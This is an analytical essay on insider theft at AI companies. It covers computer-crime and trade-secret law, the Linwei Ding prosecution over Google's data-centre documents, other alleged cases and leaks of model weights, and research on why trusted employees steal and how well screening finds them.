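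Neither of the two federal sections mentions model weights, although the definition covers "programs, or codes" and any form of technical information, which should be broad enough to include them. Recent laws that name weights regulate developers and exporters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a model weight and requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders. A US export rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. Neither measure made copying weights a form of theft, but lawyers on either side of a case could use the security plan that California requires as evidence of what measures the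 company itself thought necessary.

### Van Buren and the employee whose password works

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors used to charge employees under it for misusing data they were allowed to see, and the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the law covered that conduct.

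Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate for an FBI informant who had offered him about $5,000. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor, 6–3, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

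The Act defines exceeding authorized access as using one's access to obtain information that one "is not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered every rule about when and why a person may look something up. The majority held that it refers only to obtaining information through a computer that the person may use. A court should therefore consider whether the "gates" to a computer, or to an area within it, were up or down for this person. In the opinion's example, an employee may open Folder Y but not Folder X. He commits a crime under this provision if he gets into Folder X, but not if he pulls a file from Folder Y, whatever his reason. Under the government's reading, he would also commit a crime by opening a permitted file to help draft a résumé for a competitor.

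Justice Thomas, in dissent, relied on property law, under which a person's right to use someone else's property depends on the circumstances, and which protects owners against unlawful use as well as unlawful entry. Embezzlement law rests on the same idea, since a teller may hold the cash only for the bank's purposes. The majority replied that Congress had not written the Act in common-law terms. It also noted that the first version, from 1984, expressly covered people who used authorized access for purposes outside their authorization, and that Congress removed the reference to purpose in 1986. The majority declined to read that limit back into the Act.

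American computer-crime law now resembles larceny law before 1799, because guilt depends on how a person got to the information and hardly at all on what he did with it afterwards. The Supreme Court majority in Van Buren v. United States (2021) had a practical reason for preferring this rule. Employers commonly forbid personal use of work computers, so under the government's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an employee who read the news on his work computer would be committing a federal crime.

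In a footnote to Van Buren, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can put files off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too. A written rule that staff may not open a particular folder might therefore be enough. A rule about what they may do with a file after opening it looks much more like the one Van Buren broke, and the Court held that breaking it did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. So an AI company's ordinary permission settings matter legally. If every researcher's login opens every folder on the research servers, a charge of exceeding authorized access would probably fail against all of them.

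### Fraud by abuse of position in the United Kingdom

The English offence of abusing a position, in section 4 of the Fraud Act 2006, fits the copying employee better than theft does. It applies to anyone whose position carries an expectation that he will safeguard another person's financial interests, or not act against them. He must intend to make a gain, to cause a loss or merely to expose the other person to a risk of loss. The maximum sentence is ten years. The government's explanatory notes to the Act give the example of a software company employee who uses his position to clone its products and sell them.

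The prosecutor does not need to show that the owner lost the original, that the copied material was property, or that the owner had protected it well. Property still matters, because the gain or loss must be in money or other property. A better salary from a competitor qualifies, but a wish to possess the information for its own sake probably does not. The parties may also dispute whether the defendant held the right kind of position. An engineer responsible for a company's most valuable file seems a clear case, but a contractor who happened to have access is a less clear one.

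The Law Commission proposed a specific offence of misusing trade secrets in 1997, but Parliament did not adopt a general one. The National Security Act 2023 does make it a crime to obtain or disclose trade secrets without authority where there is a link to a foreign power, so its role in Britain is similar to that of section 1831.

### The engineer and the weights file

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company is cleared to read the weights file of its main commercial model. His contract forbids him to move the file off the company's systems. A week before he leaves for a competitor, he uploads a copy to his personal cloud account. The company finds out before he has shown it to anyone.

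| Charge or claim | Met | Contested | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement | He got the file through his job and acted dishonestly | Whether the file is property, and whether he ever possessed it in law | Intent to deprive the company |
| Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Copying without authorization; link to commerce | Reasonable measures; intent to benefit someone other than the owner | Nothing, if the contested points go against him |
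| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Copying without authorization | Reasonable measures | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government would benefit |
| Computer misuse | He obtained information from a computer | Whether a written policy can close a gate | Entry to an area closed to him |
| Breach of contract | Promise and breach | Size of the company's loss | Nothing |

If the engineer is charged with embezzlement, his lawyer could argue that he had only custody of the file, as the butler had only custody of the silver. A larceny charge would not help the prosecutor, since larceny also requires an intent to deprive. Under a modern statute that combines the two offences, custody no longer matters, but the prosecutor must still prove that intent. In New York, the prosecutor could instead charge the secret scientific material offence of which Aleynikov was convicted. The uploaded copy takes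 up space on the cloud provider's drives, and the engineer presumably means to keep it. A defendant could still contest whether weights are secret scientific material, since Aleynikov never disputed that Goldman's code was.

On trade-secret theft, the argument would be mostly about the engineer's intent. He might claim that he wanted a record of his own work. Aleynikov similarly told the FBI that he wanted to look over the files as a former student might reread a college paper. The prosecutor in New York could answer with code found in an online repository that Aleynikov's new employer had set up. The only evidence against the engineer is the timing, his new job and the lack of any innocent need for a terabyte of weights. A jury could infer intent from these facts, but intent is harder to prove because the company discovered the copying before he had time to use or offer the file.

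A charge of economic espionage would fail on these facts. It could still be possible if investigators found messages about a foreign state's laboratory or a government programme that would receive the model, but the competitor's nationality alone would not be enough.

The computer-misuse charge fails because the company had given him access to the file. The charge could apply if he had used a colleague's credentials, or had opened another folder containing the weights of an unreleased model he was not cleared to see. So if two engineers took equally valuable files to the same competitor, and only one had opened a folder closed to him, only that engineer would have committed this offence.

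Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove, because the company needs to show only that he broke a promise to leave the file where it was. Proving damages is harder, because the company still earns as much from the model as before and nobody else has used the copy. The company would therefore probably ask first for a court order requiring him to return and delete the file, and add a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Under that Act, a court could restrict what he does in his new job based on evidence of threatened misuse of the secret, but not merely because of what he knows.

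## What happened in the known cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding's position at Google was similar to that of the engineer with the weights file. His job allowed him to read the documents he copied, but his contract forbade him to take them. They were about chips and data centres, and he did not take a model. Nobody at Google questioned him for a year and a half. His trial in January 2026 probably made more information public about a dishonest insider at an AI company than any other case has.

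### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres. He helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train AI models, work efficiently. This work gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. His employment agreement allowed him to use that information only for Google's benefit, and barred him from keeping copies when he left and from doing outside work that conflicted with Google's business.

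He had already been looking for another job. The Wire China, a business magazine that followed the trial, dates his first messages with a Chinese recruiter to August 2020. Over the next two years the recruiter put him in touch with six companies in China, but none hired him. One thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another worried that Google's systems were so different from other companies' that people who had learned on them might not adapt elsewhere. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and the two men spoke in May.

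On 21 May 2022 Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal cloud account. He had copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the note-taking app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which, according to the indictment, helped him avoid immediate detection. He did the same in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares, and he accepted without telling Google.

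Accounts of the copying period differ. The indictment dates it from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a US Department of Justice press release issued after the verdict, gives April 2023 as the end. Bloomberg Government reported from the closing arguments that the copying lasted 18 months, which would put the start in late 2021. The indictment's dates are the most precise, and the upload logs described at trial support its starting date. The indictment is a little less clear about the order of events. The earliest Rongshu emails it mentions are from 13 June, which could suggest that Ding started copying before anyone wanted to hire him, but the trial evidence puts his first call with Yuan in the same month as the first upload.

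In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding about Google's internal document library, invited him to describe it to Rongshu's programmers, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. Ding still worked at Google and already had hundreds of the documents in his own account.

Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. Several turned the company down, one because the pitch did not explain the technology in enough detail. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail.

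Ding parted ways with Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for linking thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups, and gave as a reference a Google vice-president who had never met him. Prosecutors said that Ding had set up the email address he supplied for this man, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a scheduled reference call. MiraclePlus admitted him and later took 7% of Zhisuan. On 24 November 2023 he pitched to investors on a stage in Beijing. Five days later he circulated a company document saying that Zhisuan had experience with Google's platform and would "replicate and upgrade it".

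### How Google found out

The indictment lists many safeguards that Google had in place at the time. Google logged employees' transfers to outside storage services. Software and human analysts compared where staff scanned their badges with where they logged in, and an account that appeared to be in two places at once set off an alert. Google also limited the network access of employees who travelled to China. The logs recorded Ding's uploads, since Google was able to reconstruct them later, but nobody acted on them when they happened.

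On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account (66, according to The Wire China), and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. where Ding was. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office.

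Ding told Fuller that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He swore in an affidavit that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession. Fuller closed the case. Ding had not mentioned the more than 1,000 files from the year before, and he kept them.

Another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December so that he would seem to be in California. If Ding also logged in from China on those days, his logins conflicted with his badge records, which is the kind of mismatch Google's location alerts were meant to catch. The indictment mentions no alert.

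On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer that month, and he resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google received a tip about his appearance on the Beijing stage. It cut off his network access, locked his laptop, and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. FBI agents raided his house on 6 January, the day before his flight.

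The theft was discovered 19 months after the first upload, compared with a median of 12 months in ACFE's survey of fraud cases, though a single case proves little about how long such thefts usually last. The logs that exposed Ding on 29 December were already available during the inquiry on 8 December, and Fuller could have searched further back than one week's uploads. Google accepted a signed statement from Ding, which a bank would not do with a teller whose drawer was short. But nothing was missing at Google, and it had no ready way to check whether Ding had deleted his copies.

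### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they raised this to seven, one for each category of secret, and added seven matching counts of economic espionage. The number of files varies between reports, largely because each counts something different. The government counted 1,255 documents in total, about 14,000 pages, and called 105 of them, totaling 2,425 pages, trade secrets. The "more than two thousand pages" in the department's statement therefore covers only the trade secrets.

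The defence said that Ding was a habitual note-taker who wanted to remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone, or even that he had opened them after uploading them. His lawyers also disputed that the documents were secret, arguing that many staff could open them and that patents had already made some of the information public. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which says that Google restricted the secrets in all seven categories to employees whose duties related to them. The government's experts testified that the documents would have let him skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer, work that had taken Google more than ten years. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the jury took three hours on 29 January 2026 to convict him on all 14 counts.

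Judge Vince Chhabria let Ding's theft convictions stand and in June refused his request for a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But he put off deciding whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government, which economic espionage requires.

Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a hearing at which Chhabria told prosecutors that they had tied the theft to Ding's uploads, which ended in April 2023. Their evidence of his dealings with state bodies came from that autumn. By then Ding was talking to a state-owned company in Shanghai about an investment of 10 million yuan, and in December he applied to a government talent programme. Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from his actions in September.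 Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the same files to his own computer in December, after those contacts, but the judge doubted that they had ever asked the jury to treat the download as a theft.

On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex quotes him as saying the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A thief can keep a copy for months before deciding what to do with it, and in Ding's case that delay led to his acquittal on the more serious charges.

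On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years on each theft count. For a non-citizen, a sentence of a year or more for theft can make deportation close to automatic, which may be why the judge stopped a day short. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

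Anthony Levandowski, an earlier Google engineer, received a longer sentence of 18 months for stealing self-driving car secrets. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. He was also fined $95,000 and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his prison term.

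Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. American prosecutors usually cannot appeal an acquittal, but they can here because the jury had already convicted him, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial.

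On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department acted under a January 2023 law targeting foreigners who take part in or profit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. Unlike the espionage charge, the law does not require a link to a government. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

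### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. No plea has been reported, and he is presumed innocent. The following account comes from prosecutors and the company.

OpenAI staff found the recording device on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog's summary of the Justice Department's announcement, the company concluded that someone had concealed it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. Cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates. Prosecutors allege that he entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another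 room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him that day. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that he had tickets to Saudi Arabia, his home country, for 12 October. A court has since ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted with the case, but prosecutors have not given a motive or alleged that a foreign government directed him.

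The OpenAI engineer is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with theft. Ding had access to the documents he copied, but according to the complaint, the engineer had no authority to enter the room or join the meetings in it. His job got him into the building, but if the allegations are true, he acted more like a burglar than an embezzler.

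The engineer allegedly targeted a room that hosted meetings on confidential technical, commercial and strategic matters, so a recorder there could have picked up ideas that nobody had yet written down. File access logs would not show such a loss. OpenAI says that the engineer took no model weights, source code or customer data. That is believable, since a microphone cannot copy a file, but outsiders have only the company's word for it, and the charges do not cover what else he may have had access to in his job.

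### Lawsuits over departing staff

Most disputes about departing employees never become criminal cases. In the one closest to Ding's, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. According to its complaint, Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares, and copied confidential files about the company's chatbot, Grok, to his personal storage a few days before resigning. xAI said it discovered the copying about two weeks later in a review of its logs, and that Li admitted it in a handwritten statement. A federal judge soon temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI.

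xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get its secrets and alleging that a second engineer had sent source code to his own devices. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told them to take anything or used what they took. Hiring someone who copied a secret is therefore not enough to make a company liable.

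In September 2025, Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale manager. It accused the manager of taking more than 100 confidential documents about its customers. Mercor replied that the manager might have old files in a personal account and that it had no interest in them.

Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. But if xAI's account is right, it found the theft within about two weeks by reviewing its logs, while Google missed Ding's for 19 months. xAI had an obvious reason to look, because an engineer had just left for a competitor. Ding still worked at Google throughout, so no resignation prompted a search there.

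### Weights that leaked from outside the developer

The two well-known leaks of model weights came from outsiders who had permission to hold the files. In February 2023 Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use the models commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The full set was roughly 220 gigabytes, which a home internet connection could download overnight. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the copies kept spreading, and nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the link. That July Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download.

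In January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only as an online service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. Mistral did not force its removal, and Mensch suggested only that the person who had posted it might credit the company.

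The Mistral leak is closer to embezzlement of weights than anything Ding did. Mistral had given the file to a customer for a limited purpose, as the merchant in the 1473 case gave his bales to a carrier, and an employee of the customer who had the file through his job leaked it in violation of those terms. But the employee did not work for Mistral, he gave the model away instead of selling it, and Mistral reacted mildly.

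| Case | Access | Asset | Buyer or user | Duration | Discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Authorised for his job | Chip and data-centre documents | His own start-up, prosecutors said | Nearly a year of uploads | Tip, 19 months after the first upload | Seven theft convictions, a year less a day in prison; both sides appealing |
| Engineer, OpenAI (alleged) | No right to enter the room | Executives' conversations | None alleged | About two days | Staff found the device | Charged with interception; in custody |
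| Li, xAI (alleged) | Authorised for his job | Files about Grok | None shown; he was joining OpenAI | A few days at most | Log review, about two weeks later | Order limiting his work; separate suit against OpenAI dismissed in February 2026 |
| LLaMA, Meta | Given to approved researchers | Weights | Anyone | About a week after release | Public post | Nobody identified |
| "Miqu", Mistral | Given to a customer | Weights of an old model | Anyone | Not known | Public post, recognised within days | Mistral left it online |

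### Whether an employee has stolen frontier weights

There appears to be no publicly proven case of an employee of a leading AI developer stealing the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Ding's files described the machines that train models. xAI accused Li of taking confidential files about Grok, but public accounts do not establish that they included weights. The leaked LLaMA and Mistral files were weights, but neither leak came from an employee of the developer, and Mistral described its model as old.

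The absence of known cases of this kind is some evidence that such thefts are uncommon, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that five developers had each let 200 people copy their weights for three years, and that one in a thousand of those people stole the weights each year. There would have been three thefts. If each had a one in five chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be about one half. If one person in a hundred had stolen the weights each year, there would have been 30 thefts, and the chance that none became public would be about one in 800. These figures are invented, but they show roughly why the absence of known cases is evidence against frequent theft but compatible with a few thefts.

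The chance that a theft becomes public depends largely on what the thief does next. If he posted the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, the theft would be public knowledge within days. If he sold them to a company that offered the model to the public, users might recognise its answers, as they did with Mistral's. A foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to run the model secretly on its own machines, and the theft would then come to light only if the developer found signs of it in its logs or someone talked.

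Even a developer that discovered a theft might keep quiet. Google treated Ding's 66 uploads as an internal matter and closed it with an affidavit, and the public would not have learned of them without the tip. Admitting that its weights were stolen would alarm a company's customers, investors and regulators, and might weaken any later argument in court that it had taken reasonable steps to protect the weights. But a developer that wanted to stop a competitor from using a stolen model would probably have to sue, and its complaint would normally be public.

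Careless thieves are also more likely to be discovered. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks cases of Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases share features with Ding's but are seldom so blatant. Ding went from investor to investor promoting the technology he was accused of stealing, and a tip about a public pitch exposed him. Without that pitch, he might well have flown to Beijing on 7 January with the files on his computer, while Google had on record an affidavit in which he said he had deleted them.

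## Why trusted employees steal, and how far screening can find them

The best-known explanation of why trusted people steal comes from Donald Cressey, an American sociologist who interviewed embezzlers in prison and set out his theory in *Other People's Money* (1953). In his account, the embezzler has a financial problem that he feels he cannot share with anyone. He sees that he could solve it in secret by violating his position of trust, and he describes the act to himself in terms that let him still think of himself as honest.

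A bookkeeper with gambling debts, for example, may be too ashamed to ask his family for money. He keeps the accounts, so he knows how to hide a missing $500, and he tells himself he is borrowing it until payday.

### Cressey's prison interviews

Cressey described part of his research in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (1952). Over two years he interviewed about 125 prisoners, 65 of them in Illinois, 40 in Indiana and 20 in California. He chose people who had accepted a position of trust in good faith and then committed a crime by violating it, whatever the offence was called. This excluded anyone who had taken a job in order to steal.

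Cressey wanted to test a theory of Edwin Sutherland's, who had directed his earlier research. Sutherland thought that people learn crime from others and turn to it when they have met more attitudes that favour breaking the law than oppose it. So Cressey asked the prisoners where they had learned to steal and where they had learned to justify it.

The embezzlers took money, and hid that it was gone, using skills their work required, so they had not needed criminals to teach them. All but one said that anyone in the same job could have done it as easily. One accountant said he had learned everything in school and in ordinary practice, since advanced courses teach students how to detect embezzlement.

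In at least 80% of cases, neither the prisoner nor Cressey could identify where the prisoner's justifications had come from. Some prisoners who had "borrowed" money and believed they had taken no more than they could repay did not consider themselves criminals. Businessmen who had spent customers' deposits thought this was close to normal practice.

Cressey concluded that predicting theft from a person's past contacts was impractical, because an observer would have to follow nearly all of those contacts throughout the person's life. That makes it hard for employers to screen staff, especially since any competent employee has the skills to steal and almost everyone has heard the excuses for it.

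### The fraud triangle and its critics

Accountants later turned Cressey's three conditions into the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalization. Cressey never used the term. *Beyond the Fraud Triangle* (Schuchter and Levi, 2015) credits much of the original idea to Svend Riemer, who wrote about it in 1941. According to *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises* (Moore and Pope, 2026), a 1991 work by Albrecht did much to popularize the name, and American auditing standards adopted the three elements in 2002, after the Enron scandal. *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* (2021) counts 8,584 studies and papers in which the triangle appears.

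The fraud triangle is looser than Cressey's original theory. Cressey's financial problem had to be one that the person felt unable to share, while "pressure" can mean almost any reason for wanting money, which makes the newer theory easy to confirm. Moore and Pope cite a review in which 27 of 33 studies supported all three elements, but they doubt that the triangle can predict fraud. Cressey did not claim that his own book could do so. He wrote in 1973 that it gave only four pages to prevention and repeat offending, and that as far as he knew nobody had ever used those ideas in a programme.

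Researchers have also disagreed about how the elements combine. One group multiplied them, so that a zero for opportunity, motivation or attitude would mean no fraud. Another added them, so that a strong motive could make up for a weak opportunity. Schuchter and Levi tested whether the triangle applies universally by interviewing 13 convicted fraudsters in Switzerland and Austria, most of them very senior. Several said that they had felt no pressure and needed no excuse, because they had not thought they were doing wrong. If that is true, opportunity alone can be enough, and the multiplied model is wrong. But their claim that they saw nothing wrong in what they did is also just the kind of excuse that Cressey described.

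Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, repeated Cressey's study with 25 men in American federal prisons for crimes committed through their jobs. About half mentioned no problem they had felt unable to share. The evidence that the men made excuses for their crimes was strong, and Klenowski and Copes judged the support for Cressey's theory as a whole to be moderate.

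But prisoners give their excuses after the event, so interviews cannot easily show whether an excuse helped to cause the crime. Schuchter and Levi describe an experiment in which accounting students who said they would commit fraud readily justified it afterwards, even when they did not have to explain themselves to anyone. *Strain, coping and sustained fraud offending* (2020), which draws on interviews with serious workplace fraudsters in Australia, suggests that excuses matter most for the first offence, and that how a person copes with the strain may better explain why he continues. An embezzler often has to hide a shortage for months, while an employee who copies a file once may have little to cope with.

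*White-Collar Crime and the Study of Embezzlement* (Green, 1993) raises a different objection. People charged with embezzlement include those who took the job honestly and those who took it to steal, people of high and low standing, and some who also steal outside work. Green mainly objected that scholars treated them all as white-collar criminals, but such a mixed group is also unlikely to fit one theory. Cressey avoided part of this problem by studying only people who began in good faith, so his theory does not cover an employee whom a competitor or a foreign intelligence service planted.

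### Employees who take their work to a new employer

The closest research on people who steal information comes from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed 48 cases prosecuted in the United States. At the time of the theft, 65% of the thieves had already accepted a job at another company or started a competing one. Almost three-quarters had authorised access to what they took, and 56% stole within a month of leaving.

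The researchers sorted the cases into two types. An "Entitled Independent" acts mostly alone and takes material to a new job or a side business. An "Ambitious Leader" recruits others to steal for a larger plan, such as a competing product.

| | Entitled Independent (27 cases) | Ambitious Leader (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Broke a signed intellectual property agreement | 41% | 48% |
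| Stole within own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Had helped to develop the material | 37% | 62% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Deceived the employer outright | 22% | 43% |

In Moore and colleagues' model, an Entitled Independent comes to feel that the work belongs to him as he spends time on it and is praised for it. One of the researchers met a high-risk employee who had heard that his efforts had saved the company "millions of dollars". If he is refused a raise or promotion, an Entitled Independent may look for another job and take the material with him. More than a third of these employees took it just in case. Few lied to their employers, and the researchers suggest many did not think they were doing anything wrong.

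The evidence for this feeling of ownership is thin. It comes from interviews in some of the cases and from the finding that 60% of the thieves had either helped to develop what they stole or signed an agreement about it. Only 37% had helped to develop it, and signing an agreement that says the company owns the work hardly suggests that a person thinks he owns it.

Ambitious Leaders left more traces because they had to coordinate with others. A department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents, sent in resignations for himself and all of them over a weekend, and started work with the whole group at a competitor the following week.

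The CERT team had hoped to find a single pattern. According to a chapter of its guide to insider threats on InformIT, almost every case of computer sabotage followed the same course, but thefts of intellectual property did not, so the model has two types. Green's point about embezzlers seems to apply here too.

Moore and colleagues warn that their findings cannot be generalised with any confidence. They chose cases with enough public detail to study, and employers settle most such matters in private. In *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases*, Hanley, Dean and colleagues (2011) cite a survey whose respondents said that 72% of insider incidents were handled without legal action or the police. The CERT researchers also had no comparison group of employees who resigned and took nothing, so these figures don't show how much a resignation or a grievance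 raises the risk.

### What remains of Cressey's theory for copied files

Cressey's first condition mostly doesn't apply to an employee moving to a competitor. He may hide the job offer from his employer, but it is good news, unlike a gambling debt. The second condition applies almost unchanged. Nobody in the 48 cases relied on a system administrator's privileges to steal, and copying a file is an ordinary skill.

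Employees can probably excuse copying a file more easily than taking money. An embezzler who claims to be borrowing has to imagine putting the money back, while the owner of a copied file still has it. An employee who copies files can also say that he wrote the material, or that he only wants a record of his work. Aleynikov and Ding both said roughly this.

Founding a start-up, as Ding did, can create a kind of pressure, because a founder has to show investors that he can deliver. But this pressure is commercial and nothing to be ashamed of.

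An employee who publishes weights because he believes everyone should have them may have no financial problem and feel no guilt, and he might even consider the leak honest. Only Cressey's second condition clearly applies to him. The CERT cases concern theft for business advantage, so they provide almost no evidence about such people. Nobody knows whether the person who leaked Meta's LLaMA weights had this kind of motive.

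The evidence for recruitment by a state is overstated more often than the evidence for other explanations. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, studied 29 insiders who stole intellectual property from American organisations for foreign ones. In six cases the foreign organisation made the first contact and supplied money or technical means. In 12 it knew of the theft, but it is unclear who approached whom, and in 11 the insider acted on his own initiative. Nearly all the thieves wanted to help a competitor or start a business. Many of the beneficiaries were companies, so the six approaches did not necessarily come from governments.

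Recruitment can be gradual. In one of these cases, an outsider invited a senior research engineer to lecture in the country where he was born. A foreign organisation offered him consulting work there, and over more than five years it paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets, sending the money to relatives. An engineer like him might well have been honest when he was hired, and he could have used the same excuses as Cressey's prisoners. A planted employee needs no excuse, because he never accepted the employer's trust in good faith.

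### Background checks and warning signs

Employers in the 2026 ACFE survey had run a background check on 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing. About 56% of all perpetrators had therefore passed a check, and employers had hired another 8% despite what a check showed. Of all perpetrators, 4% had an earlier fraud conviction, and another 6% had been charged with fraud but not convicted. A ban on hiring people with fraud convictions could have prevented at most about 4% of these cases.

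Background checks can still be useful despite these figures, because applicants rejected after a check never had the chance to steal from that employer and so do not appear in the survey. But a check only describes a person at the time of hiring. Only 10% of perpetrators had been in the job for less than a year at the time of the fraud, and 44% had been there for more than five years. If the feeling of ownership that Moore and colleagues describe grows as employees do the work, a check at hiring cannot detect it.

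Warning signs during employment look more promising. Examiners who were asked about 20 kinds of behaviour reported at least one in 84% of perpetrators. The most common were living beyond one's means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (17%). Separately, 45% of perpetrators had trouble at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor evaluation, fear of losing the job or a refused raise.

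The examiners answered after they knew who was guilty, and an expensive car looks more suspicious once its owner is known to be a thief. Some of the signs also work poorly at AI companies. High spending is weak evidence of theft among engineers as well paid as Aleynikov was, and an employee with a job offer from a competitor may not behave any differently.

A more important gap in the survey is that ACFE asked only about perpetrators, so the results do not show how many honest employees also have money trouble, a divorce or a bad temper.

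### One thief among 1,000 employees

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a thief. Suppose also that 84% of thieves show a warning sign, as in the ACFE survey, and that 20% of honest employees show it too, which is an assumption. Screening for the sign would flag about 200 honest employees and have an 84% chance of flagging the thief, so each flagged person would have about a one in 240 chance of being the thief.

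The sign raises the chance that a given employee is the thief from one in 1,000 to one in 240, and its absence lowers the chance to about one in 5,000. But 199 or 200 of the people on the list are innocent, and 16% of the time the thief is not on it.

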